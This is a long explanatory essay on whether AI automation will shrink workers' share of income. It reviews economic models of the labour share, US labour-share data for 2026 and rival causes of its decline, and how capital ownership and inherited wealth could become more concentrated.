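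Breakaway lasts only if each advance in automation generates enough extra saving to cover the rising cost of the next one. It doesn't require nearly full automation, since owners may be able to finance more machines while people still do many jobs. The model is purely theoretical, and Edhan and Hellman don't estimate how close any real economy is to breakaway.

Breakaway can also happen while wages are rising. Adding more AI reduces workers' total income only if the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is greater than one divided by ordinary capital's share of income. That threshold is 2.5 if capital's share is 40%, and three if it is 33%, as in Yango's model.

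As the economy approaches full automation, workers' income depends on how fast human tasks disappear and how fast the remaining ones gain value. If the share of tasks that need people falls from 2% to 1%, workers' total income halves unless their work in the remaining tasks becomes twice as valuable. Their income can fall to zero, whereas in Restrepo's basic model it settles at a positive level.

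The two models differ because Restrepo lets people keep doing work that machines can also do, while Edhan and Hellman limit people to tasks that machines haven't taken over. In Restrepo's model, a repair worker can go on repairing things for $40,000, since that still saves four units of compute. His assumption seems more realistic for a driver who can still carry parcels in a city full of robots. It is less convincing for a factory that firms have rebuilt around machines, where people may have no safe place to stand.

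## Why might the labour share not fall to zero?

In Restrepo's model, the labour share tends to zero because compute keeps growing while the number of people doesn't. The share might stay above zero if customers insist on having some things done by people, savers stop paying for more machines, or new tasks for people keep appearing.

### Goods that people want from people

A robot may one day play every note of a piano concerto perfectly, and some of the audience will still prefer a human pianist. Economists call such a performance a human-intrinsic good, meaning that buyers want it partly because a person provides it. In his Forethought essay, Trammell shows that even a mild taste for these goods could keep the labour share high. He measures people's satisfaction with a utility function:

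utility = 10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

In a model with two kinds of goods, machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human-intrinsic goods at most one, so people could live well without the second kind. But each extra unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the one before, and machines can multiply while people's working hours are limited.

In a competitive market, the price of each good is proportional to what one more unit adds to utility. If L stays at one, then:

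labour share = e^−1 ÷ (10 × K × e^−K + e^−1)

| Machine-made goods per person | Machine-made goods that one unit of human work buys | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 12% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 810 | 99% |

In the bottom row, people have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them, so they spend nearly all their income on each other's work. Human work also becomes a luxury. When there are five machine-made goods per person, someone with less than about 38% of the average income buys no human work at all, while an extremely rich person spends about five-sixths of their budget on it.

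The result depends on the ceiling of ten. Near the ceiling, doubling the supply of machine-made goods cuts the value of an additional unit by more than half, so total spending on them falls. If each doubling cut that value by exactly half, the labour share would stay constant.

In Trammell's model, the labour share can stay high even if robots can build robots without any help and people matter only because customers want them. Standard growth models tend to miss this possibility because they treat everything the economy makes as a single product. In those models, the labour share can stay high only if people remain essential for making machines as well as consumer goods.

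### How many goods are like this?

Alex Imas, an economist who co-wrote *Organizing Intelligence*, argues in *What will be scarce?* that concerts are only a small part of the category. He expects AI to shift spending towards a "relational sector" that includes care, teaching, therapy and hospitality. One of his examples is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store.

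Spending patterns partly support Imas's argument. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. He also points to farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheaper, people could eat only so much, and they spent the rest of their rising incomes on other things.

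In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy instead of one of many raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but that of an AI-made print by only 21%. Bidders apparently felt that AI could always make another.

Imas accepts that the labour share may fall but argues that it will remain substantial. He notes that relational services already employ almost 50 million Americans. That figure probably overstates his case. Schools employ teachers today because no machine can do the whole job, so those jobs don't show that parents would pay extra for a human teacher if a machine taught just as well. The art experiment is a better test of whether people would pay extra for human work, but exclusivity matters much more for art than for a haircut or a maths lesson.

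### Why machines could still take most of the spending

Despite his own example, Trammell expects the labour share to fall towards zero. Natural beaches, historical artefacts, minerals and patented products will stay scarce as well as human work, and their owners could collect the money that people no longer spend on ordinary goods. In the United States, mining accounts for 1.2% of GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation account for 1.1%, and wages in that sector for less than 0.6%.

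Contests such as wars, lawsuits and advertising campaigns can also absorb any number of machines, because each side wants more than its rival has. If a side's success depends on its share of the total, doubling everyone's machines halves the value of each one, so the contest takes the same share of spending as before. Litigation might take less, because extra legal work eventually stops changing the verdict. War might take more, because if the larger army almost always wins, another machine is worth as much to a general with a million of them as to one with a thousand.

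Some wants may have no limit. Trammell's example is a philanthropist who uses machines to create happy artificial minds and values the millionth as much as the first. Suppose everyone had this option and valued each unit of machines used this way at 0.1 units of utility. With ten units of machines per person, the labour share would be 27%, compared with 99% without the option. With 100 units, it would be less than 4%. People might also value each extra year of life as much as the one before.

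Human services also cost time. A concert takes up an evening, and if machines can provide a much better evening, the concert may be empty even if tickets are free. Trammell illustrates this with a second function:

utility = (1 − L) × N × (1 − e^−K) + L

Here L is the fraction of their time that people spend on human-intrinsic goods, and N is the quality of the machine-made alternative. When machine-made goods are plentiful, people spend all their time on the human kind if N is 0.9 and none if it is 1.1. The same applies to taxis, because passengers who prefer a driverless car wouldn't take a human driver even for free. Nursing is less threatened, because a patient spends much the same time being washed or fed whether a person or a machine does it.

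### New products

Trammell and Imas disagree mainly about inventions. Drinks companies, for example, kept inventing new drinks, and Coca-Cola's original recipe fell from more than 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to less than 20% today. If they had only made more of the same two sodas, people would have tired of the more plentiful one, and the scarcer one would have become more valuable. In Trammell's first function, new products raise the ceiling above ten. If AI keeps inventing them, machine-made goods may never become worthless at the margin.

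In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell points out that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human-intrinsic goods since the Dark Ages. Societies have become hundreds of times richer since then, yet the share of spending on human performers is still close to zero. The purchases of today's billionaires are therefore weak evidence of what ordinary people will buy once they are that rich, because ordinary people will then also be able to buy products that don't exist yet.

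Joachim Hubmer found that richer American households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to produce. This pushes the labour share up as the country grows richer, but the share still fell because new technology created more uses for capital.

Imas also expects people to keep buying human work for status. In another of his experiments, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others couldn't get it. But status doesn't have to come from human work. Trammell notes that rich people also compete by owning sports teams and rocket companies. Those who compete through investments will tend to end up with more of the wealth, so their tastes will have more influence on what the economy produces.

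If the labour share stays high, who benefits will depend on which human services survive. Millions of people can watch the same footballer, while a carer can look after only a few patients. Suppose an economy has 1,000 workers, an income of $100 million and a labour share of 20%, so the average wage is $20,000. If ten stars earn $16 million between them, the other 990 workers earn only about $4,000 each, so a positive labour share would do little for most workers.

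### When savers stop adding machines

Albrecht questions whether the number of machines would keep growing. Savers will pay for another machine only if its earnings cover its depreciation and a normal return, which he calls impatience and puts at 3–5% a year. If adding machines pushes the earnings of each one too low to cover both, savers stop adding them and the labour share stops falling.

The earlier constant-elasticity example shows what this means in numbers. Take an elasticity of two, a weight of 40% on capital, and an economy whose capital is worth one year's output. Each dollar of capital then earns 40 cents a year before depreciation. As firms add machines, this return falls, but never below a certain level:

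lowest return = 0.4^(2 ÷ (2 − 1)) = 0.4² = 16%

The return has a floor because, at this elasticity, machines can produce something even with hardly any workers. If savers require 5% and machines lose 8% of their value each year, an investment has to earn only 13%. It always does, so capital grows without limit and the labour share tends to zero. If better models make old machines obsolete so fast that depreciation is 25%, an investment has to earn 30%, and accumulation stops when:

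capital share = 16% ÷ required return = 16 ÷ 30 = 53%

| Depreciation | Required return | Capital when accumulation stops | Capital share | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 13% | It never stops | Tends to 100% | Rise without limit |
| 18% | 23% | 12 times the initial amount | 70% | +97% |
| 25% | 30% | 2.9 times | 53% | +29% |
| 30% | 35% | 1.6 times | 46% | +11% |

Workers here earn the most in the top row, even though their share of income disappears there. High depreciation preserves their share only by discouraging investment, which also leaves them with fewer machines to work with and so lowers their pay.

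Estimates of how fast AI equipment loses value vary widely. Albrecht considers 30% a year plausible for the most advanced hardware. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, uses 18%, a rate that covers both chips that become obsolete within about three years and buildings that last for decades. Official American statistics imply 33–55% a year for software, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026).

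*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) points out that obsolete chips can still be useful because companies can move them to less demanding work. Investors and executives disagree about how quickly chips lose their value. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, reports that the investor Michael Burry expects the largest technology companies to understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, says software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal adds that a chip can still work without having earned enough to justify its purchase.

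### Does obsolescence really set a limit?

Machines often become obsolete because newer ones do the same work for less, though Albrecht treats cheaper machines and obsolescence as separate effects. Suppose robots physically wear out by 5% a year and the price of a robot with given abilities falls by 20% a year. An investor loses about 25% a year, as in the third row of the table, so a robot that costs $1 has to earn 30 cents a year. A year later, an equally good robot costs 80 cents and has to earn only 24 cents. After three years it has to earn about 15 cents, which is below the 16 cents it can always earn, so accumulation can then continue without limit.

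If progress stops instead, robots lose only 5% of their value a year and the required return drops to 10%, which is also below the floor. Obsolescence of this kind can therefore delay unlimited accumulation but not prevent it. Physical wear is a more lasting obstacle, because next year's robot will wear out just as fast.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that AI models lose value because competitors release better ones, and that the price of running AI of a given quality falls by about 70% a year.

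The floor depends on how easily machines can replace people. If the elasticity of substitution is one or less, there is no floor, and accumulation always stops unless technology keeps improving. The floor is 1% at an elasticity of 1.25, 32% at five, and 40% for perfect substitutes. A floor of 32% is enough for unlimited accumulation even with 25% depreciation. Better technology also raises the floor. If the same machines and workers could produce twice as much, it would double from 16% to 32%.

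Full automation would therefore make unlimited accumulation more likely. So would patient savers, and Albrecht notes that savers may accept lower returns as they become wealthier. A shortage of land or energy would make it less likely, because the return on machines could keep falling however well they replaced workers. But the income might then go to the owners of land and power stations, without raising the labour share.

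Albrecht is right that the labour share can fall to exactly zero only if returns to capital stay high enough for accumulation to continue forever. But his examples of where accumulation might stop include capital shares of 70% and 80%, which would leave workers with 20–30% of income, about half their current share or less.

### Would new tasks go to people?

In the ten-task example, a new task for people offset the effect of automation on the labour share. New kinds of work have often appeared, and Imas notes that about six in ten of the jobs people hold today didn't exist in 1940.

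Wossnig tested this idea in a simulated economy of 2,000 households, where robots gradually take over about 95% of routine tasks and AI takes over about 99% of cognitive ones. The labour share falls during the transition, then settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear, or about 60% if new tasks balance automation. More new tasks also mean somewhat lower output, because more income goes to workers, who save less of it than owners do, so the economy builds fewer machines.

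The labour share is still 40%, even though people do so few of the tasks, because Wossnig assumes that machines are poor substitutes for people within each type of work, with an elasticity of 0.6. The remaining human tasks therefore become more valuable as machine work increases, as repairs did in the delivery economy before machines could do them. Wossnig also sets the pace and extent of automation in advance, so the simulation can't show whether people would keep the last few tasks.

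*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines eventually take over every task and the labour share tends to zero, even when one kind of task is a poor substitute for another. The remaining human tasks become more valuable, but their number shrinks faster than their value rises.

A small number of tasks that need people could still support many jobs for a while. Edhan and Hellman assume that a job needs a person as long as any of its core tasks does. Suppose each job has ten core tasks and 5% of all tasks, spread at random, need people. About 40% of jobs would then still need someone. If only 1% of tasks need people, the share falls to about 10%. Firms could reduce it further by combining the remaining human tasks into fewer jobs.

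History is a poor guide to whether new tasks would go to people under full automation. Web design went to people in the 1990s because no machine could do it, but AI that can do every kind of work could do the new tasks too.

The time that machines need to catch up therefore matters as much as the number of new tasks:

people's share of tasks = share of tasks that are new each year × years until machines can do them

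If 2% of tasks are new each year and machines take 20 years to learn them, people do 40% of all tasks. If machines take two years, people do 4%. Under full automation, machines learn new tasks immediately, so there are no tasks that only people can do.

People might do some of the new tasks, but Restrepo's ceiling on wages would apply to those too, so the labour share would still fall. New tasks could prevent this only if customers wanted people rather than machines to do them, as with a concert or perhaps a therapy session.

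## Is income already moving from workers to owners?

Income is moving from workers to owners in the United States. Workers' share of business output is at its lowest since records began in 1947, while corporate profits have roughly doubled as a share of GDP since 2000. But most of the shift happened before AI could do much office work, and the sharp fall in workers' share in 2026 was probably caused more by rising prices and booming profits in a few industries than by machines replacing people.

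### The American figures

The November edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share of nonfarm business output at 53.0% in the third quarter, a new record low. The September edition had put the second-quarter share at 52.8%, then the lowest on record, but the bureau has since revised its data, and the revised indexes imply about 53.4% for that quarter.

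The Commerce Department uses a different measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, which is all the income earned from producing the country's output. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) cites department data putting the share at 49.6% in the third quarter, and reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year below 50% since records began in 1929. In the official annual series, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*, the share was 53.0% in 2021 and 50.9% in 2025.

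| | Labour share of nonfarm business output | Employees' pay as a share of gross domestic income |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% | 49.6% |
| Part of the economy | Businesses outside farming, about 76% of GDP | All of it, including government and housing |
| The self-employed | Adds an estimate of their pay | Counts none of their income as pay |
| Depreciation | Part of output | Part of income |
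| Taxes on production | Part of output | Part of income |

The income of the self-employed is hard to divide between labour and capital because it mixes pay for work with a return on their tools and premises. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees. If employees average $45 an hour, a plumber who works 2,000 hours for herself adds $90,000 to the Bureau's measure of labour income, whatever she actually earned, and nothing to the Commerce measure. So if an employee quits and does the same work as a contractor, the Commerce measure falls while the Bureau's barely changes.

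Depreciation has a larger effect on labour's share of income as firms buy more short-lived AI chips. Suppose an economy has an income of $100, of which $50 is pay, $16 replaces worn-out equipment and $34 is left for owners and taxes. If income grows to $102 and the extra $2 only replaces obsolete chips, pay's share of income falls from 50% to about 49%, even though the amount left for owners and taxes is still $34.

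Corporate profits have grown as a share of GDP while pay's share has shrunk. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, puts after-tax corporate profits at 5.8% of GDP in 2000, 10.7% at the end of 2024 and 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026. Part of the rise since 2000 came from tax revenue rather than from pay, because the main corporate tax rate fell from 35% to 21% in 2018. The profit figures also include profits from foreign operations.

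Quarterly figures need some caution because they are revised. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported a first estimate of 54.1% for the labour share in the first quarter of 2026. By September, the estimate was 53.7%, as cited in *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026), and the latest data imply 54.0%. Revisions of that size are almost half as large as the past year's fall of about 0.9 percentage points, but small compared with the fall of about 10 points since early 2000, when Crosby puts the share at 63.9%.

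### Have tariffs created a false decline?

The economist Joel Prakken argues in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that the labour share, when measured correctly, hasn't fallen since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The denominator of the official measure includes customs duties and other taxes on production, which go to the government rather than to workers or owners.

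Suppose businesses produce output worth $100, of which $54 goes to workers, $37 to owners and $9 to the government in these taxes. New customs duties then add $1 to prices, which raises the value of output to $101 and lowers the official labour share from 54% to 53.5%. If the taxes are excluded from output, the labour share stays at 59.3% (54 ÷ 91).

The size of the tariffs supports Prakken's argument through the first quarter of 2026, when his figures end. In the revised indexes, the official labour share fell from an average of 54.5% in 2024 to 54.0% in early 2026. Extra taxes of about $220 billion a year would account for that half-point fall. American customs receipts rose by more than that, from about $7 billion a month in 2024 to about $30 billion a month in late 2025, an increase of about $275 billion a year.

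Taxes don't explain the next six months, when the official share fell by another point, from 54.0% to 53.0%. To do so, they would have had to rise by a further $400 billion a year or more in two quarters. Profits, which don't include these taxes, rose over the same period. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports increases of $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third, both at annual rates. At least since the spring, then, income really has moved towards owners.

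Prakken also calls a falling labour share the "surefire marker" of AI agents. It would be a poor marker even without the tax problem, because many other things can lower the share.

### What happened in 2026

Simple arithmetic links the labour share to pay, productivity and prices:

change in labour share ≈ change in hourly pay − change in output per hour − change in output prices

| | Hourly pay | Output per hour | Output prices | Labour share |
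|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | +1.0% | +0.5% | +1.7% | −1.2% |
| Third quarter | +0.7% | +0.9% | +0.5% | −0.7% |
| Year to the third quarter | +4.5% | +2.1% | +4.1% | −1.6% |

The last column gives each change as a percentage of the share itself, so a 1.6% change is about 0.9 percentage points, which is consistent with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* series.

Rising prices were the main cause of the fall in labour's share of income in the second quarter. Most employers review pay only about once a year, so when prices jump, profits rise first and wages may catch up later. If they do, part of the fall will reverse. Over the year as a whole, the amount that hourly pay could buy rose by 1%, but output per hour rose by twice as much.

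AI that does people's work should mainly raise output per hour. Productivity rose by 2.1% over the past year, almost exactly the average since 1947. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, but quarterly growth varies widely. It exceeded 4% in two successive quarters of 2025, then fell to 1.2% in the next. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the judgement of Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, that the productivity gains so far predate AI.

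The distribution of profits across industries also doesn't fit the claim that AI is replacing workers everywhere. Baker compares industries between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, a period in which GDP grew by 53.5% before adjusting for inflation.

| Industry | Growth in profits |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 590% |
| Computers and electronics | 303% |
| Chemicals, mostly drugs | 292% |
| Information | 270% |
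| Food processing | 47.5% |

Oil companies and drug makers haven't multiplied their profits by replacing staff with chatbots. Percentage increases can also exaggerate an industry's importance if its profits started from a low base, as energy profits often do.

Computers and electronics are different, because the AI boom can raise profits there without replacing workers. Nvidia's operating profit, now about $310 billion a year, equals almost 1% of American GDP. Its revenue has doubled in a year. If half of that profit is new and all of it counts as American income, Nvidia alone has lowered pay's share of national income by about 0.2 points, compared with a total fall of 1.3 points from the 2025 average.

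Accounting rules make this effect appear early. When a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips, Nvidia records its profit at once, but the buyer spreads the cost over several years as depreciation. Total corporate profits therefore rise while companies are building data centres, and some of that rise will disappear as the buyers record the depreciation.

### Why the share fell before capable AI

The labour share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to an average of about 54.5% in 2024. Roughly 85% of the decline to date had happened by then, before AI agents could do much work without supervision. The Commerce measure fell by 1.3 points in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month.

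Prakken suggests that the decline before 2022 was an early effect of software that could act for people. That is possible, but researchers have proposed several rival explanations, including weaker unions, the rise of China and technological change (Hyatt, 2026, *The American Economy Is Growing, But Workers Are Getting A Shrinking Slice*).

The timing of the fall in labour's share fits trade with China better than the decline of unions. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, just as the share began to fall quickly. When a firm moves assembly abroad and keeps design and marketing at home, it pays fewer American workers for each dollar of American output. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin found that the labour share fell most in industries where imports had grown most. They estimate that imports could account for 3.3 of the 3.9 percentage points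 by which payrolls' share fell over about 25 years. This is a correlation across industries, and the industries most open to imports were often also the easiest to automate.

Most of the decline in American union membership since 1983 came before 2000. About 20% of employees belonged to a union in 1983, 13% in 2000 and 10% today. If weaker unions were the main cause, the labour share should have fallen more in the 1980s and 1990s than afterwards. Weaker unions may still have mattered later, since a workforce without a union has less power to resist when its employer threatens to move production abroad.

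The rise in market power is harder to date, because economists have to estimate markups instead of observing them. Barkai's work, which separates pure profit from the cost of capital, suggests that market power played a part. So does the shift of sales towards superstar firms, although those firms may have won their customers by being more productive. Housing matters less in the US data than in Rognlie's international data, because labour's share fell even in the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure, which excludes owner-occupied homes.

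Some of the decline comes from changes in how statisticians count. Elsby and colleagues attribute about a third of the fall in the official share to the method of estimating self-employed people's pay. The American accounts also now treat software and research as investment, where they once treated them as running costs. Suppose a company sells $100 of services and pays $60 in wages, including $10 to programmers who write software for its own use. Under the old rule, its labour share was 60%. Under the new rule, the $10 of software also counts as output, so total output is $110 and the labour share is 54.5%, even though the staff and their pay are the same.

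Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, find that counting spending on intellectual property, such as software and research, as investment in the national accounts explains the entire long-run decline in the American labour share. The decline can still be real, because if firms are spending more on software and research, their owners are acquiring valuable assets that workers don't own.

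### Other countries

Evidence that labour shares have fallen across rich countries is mixed. If technology alone were lowering them, they should have fallen in all of these countries, because businesses in each bought much the same computers. Karabarbounis and Neiman found declines in most countries from the early 1980s, while Autor and Kausik found a slight average rise between 1995 and 2021 in eleven industrial countries other than the United States. The International Labour Organization's *World Employment and Social Outlook: September 2024 Update* puts the global labour share at 52.3% in 2024, only 1.6 percentage points lower than in 2004. Almost 40% of that fall came during the pandemic years of 2020–2022.

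These figures differ in how they include the self-employed, so their levels aren't comparable. But the trends differ enough to suggest that much of the American decline comes from something particular to the United States, such as its market structure, labour laws or accounting. AI will allow a similar comparison, because firms in many countries can now rent the same models. If the labour share falls in the United States but not in other countries that use AI as heavily, AI is probably not the main cause.

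### Evidence from regions, industries and firms

Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025), in *AI Innovation and the Labor Share in European Regions*, compared European regions from 2000 onwards by how much AI they had developed. A doubling of a region's AI innovation was associated with a 0.5–1.6% fall in its labour share. Overall, AI may have lowered the average share, which was about 52%, by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points. High- and medium-skilled workers lost most, mainly through lower wages. The effect is in the direction that automation models predict, but the study covers an older generation of AI and measures where AI was developed, which is not always where it is used.

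Firooz and colleagues found that markups rose faster in AI-intensive American industries, which would tend to lower the labour share there. This is the closest American evidence on generative AI, but the pattern began before 2019, so the companies that adopt AI early may simply be those whose profit margins were already growing.

Survey answers allow a rough estimate of how much AI could have lowered the labour share by replacing staff. Bonney and colleagues found that 2% of American firms had reduced employment because of AI. Suppose those firms employ 4% of workers, since larger firms use AI more, and that each cut its staff by a tenth without losing output. Total employment would then be 0.4% lower, and the labour share would have fallen by about 0.2 percentage points, much less than it fell in 2026 alone. This estimate would be too low if many firms have stopped hiring because of AI but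 don't count that as a reduction. However, total hours worked in business still rose by 0.2% over the past year.

### How to tell AI from the other causes

Each explanation predicts a different pattern across industries.

| Cause | Where the labour share should fall most | Output per hour there | Who should gain first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doing people's work | Software, accounting, customer service and similar work | Grows faster than elsewhere | Firms that adopt AI early |
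| Spending on AI equipment | Chip makers and cloud companies | Grows mainly at suppliers | Those suppliers |
| Market power | Industries where competition has weakened | No faster | The leading firms |
| Weaker unions | Industries that used to have strong ones | No faster | Employers |
| Production moving abroad | Industries that compete with imports | Often grows, as labour-intensive stages leave | Firms that move production |
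| Dearer energy | Oil and gas | No faster | Energy producers |

The most convincing evidence that AI is shifting income from workers to owners would be a group of firms whose labour share falls and output per worker rises soon after they adopt it, while similar firms without AI see neither change. The same pattern should also appear in several countries at about the same time. A fall in the national labour share without faster productivity growth would suggest one of the other causes.

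Even a careful study of firms that use AI could miss much of the shift in income from workers to owners, because the income may move to another industry. Suppose an accounting firm has $10 million a year left after paying its suppliers, with $7 million going to staff and $3 million to owners. AI lets it do the same work with a fifth fewer people, so total pay falls to $5.6 million.

| | Pay | Accounting firm's owners | AI supplier | Firm's labour share |
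|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $7.0 million | $3.0 million | $0 | 70% |
| AI is cheap | $5.6 million | $4.0 million | $0.4 million | 58% |
| AI is expensive | $5.6 million | $3.0 million | $1.4 million | 65% |

Workers lose the same amount in both cases. But when the supplier charges more, the accounting firm's own labour share falls by less than half as much, because the AI fee is a purchase from another company and no longer counts as part of the firm's output. If the supplier has hardly any staff, the labour share of the two companies together is about 56% either way. An economist comparing accounting firms with, say, restaurants would find the modest effect in the last row but miss the $1.4 million recorded in the accounts of a software company, possibly in another country.

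## Who owns the machines, and would ownership become more concentrated?

A small minority of households owns most of American business, so a shift of income from workers to owners makes incomes more unequal even if nobody buys or sells a share. Ownership could also become more concentrated if the richest owners save more or earn better returns than everyone else and their heirs don't spend the difference.

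### Who owns what today

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) cites Federal Reserve figures on who owned company shares and mutual funds in the third quarter of 2025.

| American households, by wealth | Part of all shares and mutual funds |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 50.2% |
| Next 9% | 37.2% |
| Next 40% | 11.5% |
| Poorest half | 1.1% |

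The average household in the top row owns almost 2,300 times as much as the average household in the bottom one.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The Federal Reserve data are roughly consistent with the figure for shares. If households within each row of the table owned equal amounts, the coefficient would be 0.87, and the true figure must be higher because holdings vary within each row. The wealth figure is less certain. Trammell and Patel originally used 0.83, from a UBS report that is no longer online.

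Many people own nothing that automation could make more valuable. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% had no shares in 2022.

If wages disappeared and all income came from capital, income would be as unequal as capital is. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, above the highest on record for any country, which is 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. But people hold very different assets, and those of the rich are likely to gain more.

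### Why a house gains little from automation

Real estate, mostly their own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house an asset almost uniquely unsuited to a leap in automation. It isn't used to produce chips, robots or energy, and the very rich won't compete for it as they might for a beautiful beach. Little of its value comes from the land itself, since the price of the median American house, about $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of its value comes from an ageing building and from being near other people, and that proximity matters less if nobody has to travel to work.

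Suppose one family owns a $300,000 house and $30,000 of shares, and another owns an identical house and $3 million of shares. If shares triple in value and house prices stay the same, the first family's wealth rises by 18%, to $390,000, while the second's rises by 182%, to $9.3 million.

Housing has done much better than this in the past. In Rognlie's data, it accounted for the whole postwar rise in capital's share of income. Homes could stay valuable if customers keep paying for human services, because carers, teachers and musicians would still need to live near the people they serve.

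### How fortunes could pull apart

Trammell and Patel expect that once machines can replace workers, heavy saving by the rich will no longer push returns down and wages up. If everyone then saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a very high level, with a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. If some people persistently saved a larger fraction or earned a higher return, inequality would keep rising.

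A family that lives off its capital gets richer at a simple rate:

growth of wealth = return × fraction of income reinvested

Suppose two families each own $1 million of capital that earns 20% a year, and they pay no taxes. One reinvests 90% of its income, so its wealth grows by 18% a year. The other reinvests 60%, so its wealth grows by 12%. After 30 years, the first family has $143 million, about 4.8 times the second family's $30 million.

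| First family | Second family | Ratio of their wealth after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Earns 8%, reinvests 90% | Earns 8%, reinvests 60% | 2.0 |
| Earns 20%, reinvests 90% | Earns 20%, reinvests 60% | 4.8 |
| Earns 25%, reinvests 60% | Earns 20%, reinvests 60% | 2.2 |
| Earns 25%, reinvests 90% | Earns 20%, reinvests 60% | 15 |

The same difference in thrift matters much more when returns are high. Trammell and Patel expect returns in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%, but a shortage of land or energy could keep them close to the 8% in the first row.

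The rich already tend to save more of their income and to earn higher returns on their savings, partly because a large fund can spread the cost of expert advice over more money. Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010 the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns.

Some of the best investments aren't open to small savers. In the United States, privately held firms' share of corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to the growing importance of know-how and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. If a startup's main asset is a secret method for training robots, for example, a large investor can send experts to examine it in confidence, but the startup can't explain it to the public without also revealing it to rivals. Extreme inequality would strengthen the trend, because a firm has little reason to bear the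 costs of a stock market listing if the public has hardly any money to invest.

Today, founders and early employees receive a large part of the wealth that new firms create, and many of them weren't rich before. If AI systems founded the firms, that wealth would go to whoever owned the AI.

Differences in attitudes to risk could also concentrate ownership. Imagine an investment that either rises by 60% or falls by 40% each year, with equal probability. Its average gain is 10%, but one good year and one bad year turn $100 into $96, so someone who puts everything into it typically loses about 2% a year. Someone who keeps half their money in cash, and restores that balance every year, typically gains about 2%. The Kelly rule is a formula for choosing the mix that grows fastest in the long run. Trammell and Patel argue that if everyone had the same opportunities and saved at the same rate, people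 who roughly followed this rule would eventually own almost everything.

Inheritance would also become more important. Most young people now save from their wages, so each generation partly starts afresh. Without wages, a person's wealth would depend on how much their parents had, how many children shared it and how much the parents chose to pass on. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to protect themselves with trusts that limit what heirs can spend. Charitable foundations might grow even faster than family fortunes. American law generally makes them spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but a foundation that earned 20% and spent only the minimum would still grow by about 15%.

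### Would the fortunes last?

Great fortunes have often shrunk within a few generations. Arnott and Bernstein (2015), in the *Cato Journal*, attribute this to spending, charitable gifts, taxes, bad investments and division among heirs. A PBS article identifies spending as the main cause, because becoming rich doesn't make every family member frugal. *The Missing Billionaires*, a book discussed in the New Republic's *In Praise of the Idle Rich Wastrel*, estimates that the United States could have had 16,000 old-money billionaires if rich families had managed their money better.

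Higher returns would weaken at least one of these checks. Suppose the thrifty family in the table has three children and the other family has one. If the return is 8%, each of the three inherits about two-thirds as much as the only child, but if it is 20%, each inherits 1.6 times as much.

In a June 2026 interview with Imas and Trammell, Patel argued that a handful of people who valued accumulation for its own sake would come to dominate the economy, because their fortunes would grow fastest. Imas replied that most rich people also want comfort and admiration, and that past tycoons ended up building libraries. Trammell answered that people with a limitless appetite for wealth have always existed, but they died, and their heirs or foundations spent the money. If so, how concentrated ownership becomes depends largely on whether longer lives or stricter trusts keep such fortunes from being spent.

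AI could also give small savers access to better investments. Trammell and Patel wrote in their essay that the shift towards private ownership could continue indefinitely, but in the interview Trammell expected the long trend towards easier investing to resume, partly because AI could make it cheaper for firms to meet the disclosure rules for public companies. He also thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public soon. Imas said that if AI resembles electricity, most of the gains will go to the many companies that use it, and anyone with an ordinary index fund will share in them. Open-weight models that trail the best ones by only a few months make this more likely.

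Equal access to better funds would close only part of the gap, though. The ratio of 4.8 comes entirely from different saving rates, and people with no savings to invest would not benefit from a better fund.

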